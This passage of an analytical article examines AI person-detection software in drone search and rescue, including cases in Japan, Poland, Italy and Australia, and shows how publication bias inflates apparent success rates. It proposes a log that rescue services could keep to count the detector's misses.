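Some of the software is suitable only for competitions. Because the course mixed actors with manikins, one program tried to distinguish them so that the system could rule out a pulse in any manikin. If the program misclassified an unconscious person as a manikin, the system could reject a real pulse.

### The 2026 final

The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, overtook a team from the research organisation Battelle to win the final in November 2026 and the top prize of $1.5 million. It also won $12,500 for accurately detecting vital signs. Herschbach (2026), writing for the university, describes three simulated scenes: a military compound, a residential area after a tornado, and an attack on critical infrastructure. RoboScout's drones and robot dogs carried colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones, and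 their findings appeared as coloured pins on the medics' tablets.

A team can win such a contest even if another team missed fewer people. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that some teams did really well at identifying victims and others at triage or evacuation. Herschbach reports the prizes but not how many casualties each team found, missed or assessed correctly. Anyone considering buying a system because it won should ask for those counts for each scene.

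### Patricia Wu-Murad, Japan, 2023

The search for Wu-Murad in Japan is the best-documented case in which a detector scored well on test images and then failed on a real search. Wu-Murad, 60, disappeared on 10 April 2023 while walking an 11-mile mountain section of a trail in southern Nara. Twenty-six police officers searched with helicopters, and dog teams found no scent. The authorities stopped searching on 13 April, when they judged her chance of survival negligible. Her family then hired private teams from the United States, who searched until 30 May.

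Those teams collected their drone images between 23 April and 15 May, so even a perfect detector would probably have been too late to save her. They searched the images by eye and with Loc8, a commercial program that picks out unusual colours, and found no sign of her. On 3 May the family asked the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, where Murphy and Manzini work, for help.

Manzini and Murphy had 128 photographs and 243 videos. They took two frames from each second of video, which produced the 18,759 images described earlier. Because the search was under way, they first ran a half-trained detector to get results quickly, and later a fully trained one. They measured both on the standard HERIDAL test images only after the search had ended.

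| | Half-trained detector | Fully trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision on test images, out of 100 | 61.3 | 91.5 |
| Recall on test images | 0.614 | 0.914 |
| Frames marked in the real search | 1,522 | 1,377 |

The fully trained detector scored 91.5, statistically level with the best published result, but its 30-point gain on the test images made little visible difference in Japan. The two versions marked similar numbers of frames, although at different thresholds, and reviewers found only four images to pass on from the two sets combined. None of the four appears to show a person, but each contained something odd that the reviewers could not immediately explain.

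The detector was also better suited to some parts of the search area than others. It had been trained on images taken from high up, looking straight down, but the drone teams used that view only over river beds, farmland and trails. In the dense forest, they flew below the treetops with the camera tilted. Lost people tend to seek shelter, so the images that best suited the detector may have covered the places where people were less likely to be.

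The evidence against the detector is that it failed to mark searchers who were in plain view. Wu-Murad may not appear in any of the images, so her case does not count as a miss. She was still missing when Manzini and Murphy published their account in 2023.

### Beskid Niski, Poland, 2021

Two years earlier, a detector helped save the life of a missing 65-year-old man in south-eastern Poland. He had Alzheimer's disease and had suffered a stroke the day before. His family said he could not stand up after a fall. Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues give a detailed timeline of the search in *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*.

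| Time, 28 to 29 June 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:30 | The family reports him missing |
| 00:10 | Search on foot and by quad bike begins, with a dog |
| 03:11 | First of two thermal flights, watched by an analyst |
| 06:00 to 12:00 | Police pause the search to reorganise |
| 13:26 | A drone takes off on the flight that photographs him |
| 13:50 | The rescuers start the detection software |
| 16:20 | Heat and thunderstorms stop the search on the ground |
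| After 18:00 | An analyst goes back to checking the software's marks |
| 18:21 | The analyst confirms a mark as the missing man |
| 18:30 | Rescuers reach him |

The 4 hours and 31 minutes often quoted for this case run from when the software was first started to when the mark was confirmed, and work was paused for most of that time. The flight that photographed the man produced 121 pictures. Copying them, running the detector and checking its 32 marks took 5 minutes and 48 seconds in total. The software started processing those pictures before 14:00, but the analyst stopped and did not resume checking the marks until after 18:00. Niedzielski and colleagues call the delay unnecessary and advise teams to check marks straight after each flight.

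Over four flights, the software made 81 marks on 782 photographs, about one for every ten. The analyst reviewed all the marks in just over six minutes. In Japan the fully trained detector marked about one frame in 14, so the review work was of the same order in the successful search and the failed one.

According to the published coordinates, the man was about 260 metres from the point where the rescuers had begun planning the search, in the direction of the place where a neighbour had last seen him. Foot patrols and the dog had searched the land between those two points first, but nobody knows whether he was lying there during the night or arrived later. The thermal flights had followed roads through the meadows, so they may never have passed over him.

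The conditions suited the software. The flights took place in summer daylight with the camera pointing down, and the man was in a field. The software marked him in all three photographs in which he appeared. Murphy and Manzini contrast his normal posture and open surroundings with those of the hiker in the Japanese search, who was presumably injured and covered in dirt and leaves.

Niedzielski and colleagues also report ten test flights in which the software found 67 of 70 people in at least one photograph. Counting people this way is useful because several photographs usually cover each spot. The true miss rate could be as high as about 11 per cent even if all 70 were independent trials, and 31 of them appeared in a single flight. The forests also had no leaves during the tests, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software would work in summer woodland.

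Three of the five people who wrote the paper work for the company that makes the software. They estimate that without it, ten groups of three searchers would have needed at least two hours to cover the same ground. They also acknowledge that nobody can know how the search would have ended without the drone and software.

### Nicola Ivaldo, Italy, 2025

Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old doctor, went missing in September 2024 on Monviso, a 3,841-metre peak in the Alps. Data from his phone narrowed the search to 183 hectares of the steep north face. ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* reports that on 29 July 2025 drones took 2,600 photographs of this area in five hours. Software went through the photographs in an afternoon and picked out a cluster of red pixels, which was the helmet still on Ivaldo's body.

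According to NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*, the software listed suspicious spots but did not identify a body. The drone pilot Saverio Isola said that it had picked out pixels of a different colour. Rain and fog then delayed the team. The pilots got up at four in the morning to reach a distant point with a clear view, and flew a drone back to see what the red pixels were.

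This case suited a program that looks for unusual colours, because the helmet was bright red against rock and snow. After ten months a thermal camera would have been useless, and little of the body may have been visible from above.

One person could also have looked at all 2,600 photographs in a little over seven hours, at ten seconds each. A tired reviewer might well have overlooked a few red pixels, but nobody tested that. The phone data and the drones' ability to photograph a mountain face too dangerous to climb may have mattered as much as the software.

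### Kosciuszko, Australia, 2026

On the evening of 23 June 2026, two hikers did not return from the Dead Horse Gap track in the Snowy Mountains of New South Wales. Fire and Rescue NSW (2026) sent up a drone in cold winter weather as darkness fell. Its software marked the pair in the bush, and the operator zoomed in with the thermal camera to confirm that they were people. The hikers were signalling to the drone with the red light of a mobile phone. The operator switched on a spotlight to guide the ground party to them.

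According to Australian press reports cited by DroneXL, a trade publication, the hikers were reported overdue at about 7 pm and were roughly 500 metres off the track. Ground teams needed about four hours to reach them, and the hikers were out by around midnight. The drone must therefore have found them within about an hour of the report, and the walk through the bush took most of the time.

The fire service had set the software to report unlikely candidates. Inspector Phillip Eberle gave the example of an object with "a 35 per cent chance of being human", which the pilot would fly over and check. He said that if the service insisted on near certainty, the system would miss people. A drone that is already in the air can check this kind of false alarm in moments.

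Eberle believes the technology shortened what could have been a long search. Eberle seems to be comparing it with a search on foot, which does not show how much the software added to the drone. A pilot flying the same grid with a thermal camera might also have noticed two warm bodies on cold ground, or a red light moving in the dark. DroneXL points out that both men were awake and signalling, so the rescue does not show how well the system would find someone unconscious or too cold to signal. It also notes that the coverage gives no hit rate or count of false alarms.

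### Why a list of finds gives no success rate

This was the first time the fire service's detection software had located missing people in a live operation. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of live searches in which the software ran and found nobody. Likewise, the paper on the 2021 Polish rescue describes only one mission, although the rescuers had held a licence for their software since December 2020.

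Failures are less likely to become public because they make poor news and advertising. The next table shows the effect for 1,000 hypothetical searches, assuming that 90 per cent of finds and 5 per cent of failures reach the press or a journal.

| True share of searches with a find | Published finds | Published failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
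| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

If finds were about 20 times as likely to be published as failures, a tool that works in one search out of 20 would appear to work in about half of the published searches. That ratio is a guess, but the apparent success rate will be too high whenever finds are more likely to be published than failures.

Academic papers are somewhat less one-sided than news stories. In 2023 Murphy and Manzini could identify only three real wilderness searches that had used such software. The Polish search had found the missing person, but the Blanco River and Wu-Murad searches had not. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and commercial programs such as Loc8 have been used in other searches not included in any paper.

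Larger collections do not solve the problem if they include only successes. The drone maker DJI keeps a map of rescues, and by 2023 it had credited drones with saving 1,002 lives in 600 incidents in 39 countries. The map is good evidence that drones save lives but almost no evidence about detectors, because a person had spotted the victim on a screen in most if not all of the drone rescues that Niedzielski and colleagues reviewed. OECD's *AI-Assisted Drone Search Locates Missing Mountaineer in Italian Alps* is an entry in a monitor that links to news articles about AI. An unsuccessful search with the same software would probably have produced no article to link to.

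David Kovar of NASAR, the US National Association for Search and Rescue, told Axios' *Lost in the wild?* (2025) that AI can process images much faster and more accurately than people, but stressed that it is one resource among many. The Polish search supports his claim about speed, since six minutes of checking replaced looking through 782 photographs. None of the four searches supports his claim about accuracy, because nobody gave the same pictures to a second group of reviewers who could not see the software's marks, and the obvious misses in Japan count against it.

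### A log that counts misses

A rescue service can learn a detector's real recall even from searches in which the software failed, as long as someone eventually finds the person. The service keeps the original images and, once the location is known, works through these questions:

1. Did any image cover the spot while the person was there?
2. Can someone who knows where to look see the person, or any of their belongings, in the image?
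3. Did the detector mark them?
4. Did the reviewer accept the mark, and how long did that take?

A "no" to the first question suggests a problem with the flight plan, and a "no" to the second suggests that trees, darkness or the choice of camera hid the person. Only the third question tests the detector, and the fourth tests the review. In Poland, the first three answers were "yes", and the problem was the four-hour wait for a reviewer.

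Manzini and Murphy have published the Japanese images and their software, so others can run newer detectors on the images and count how many of the visible searchers each one marks. Privacy would keep most services from publishing their images so freely, but they could publish the four answers without them.

The log should include every search that used the software, even when a ground party or a dog found the person first. Otherwise the service will tend to record only the cases in which the software looked useful. Even a complete log will overstate recall, because people who are never found cannot be counted. They are likely to be the best hidden, so a detector would probably have missed a larger share of them than of the people who were found.

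A service can estimate what people would have found without the detector by giving the same images to two reviewers and showing the detector's marks to only one. Suppose unaided reviewers find 60 per cent of the people visible in the images, and reviewers with a detector find 80 per cent. If each search went to only one kind of reviewer, a study would need about 80 searches for each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Giving both reviewers the same images should reduce that number, but a team with 20 suitable searches a year would probably still need several years, or partners who keep the same log.
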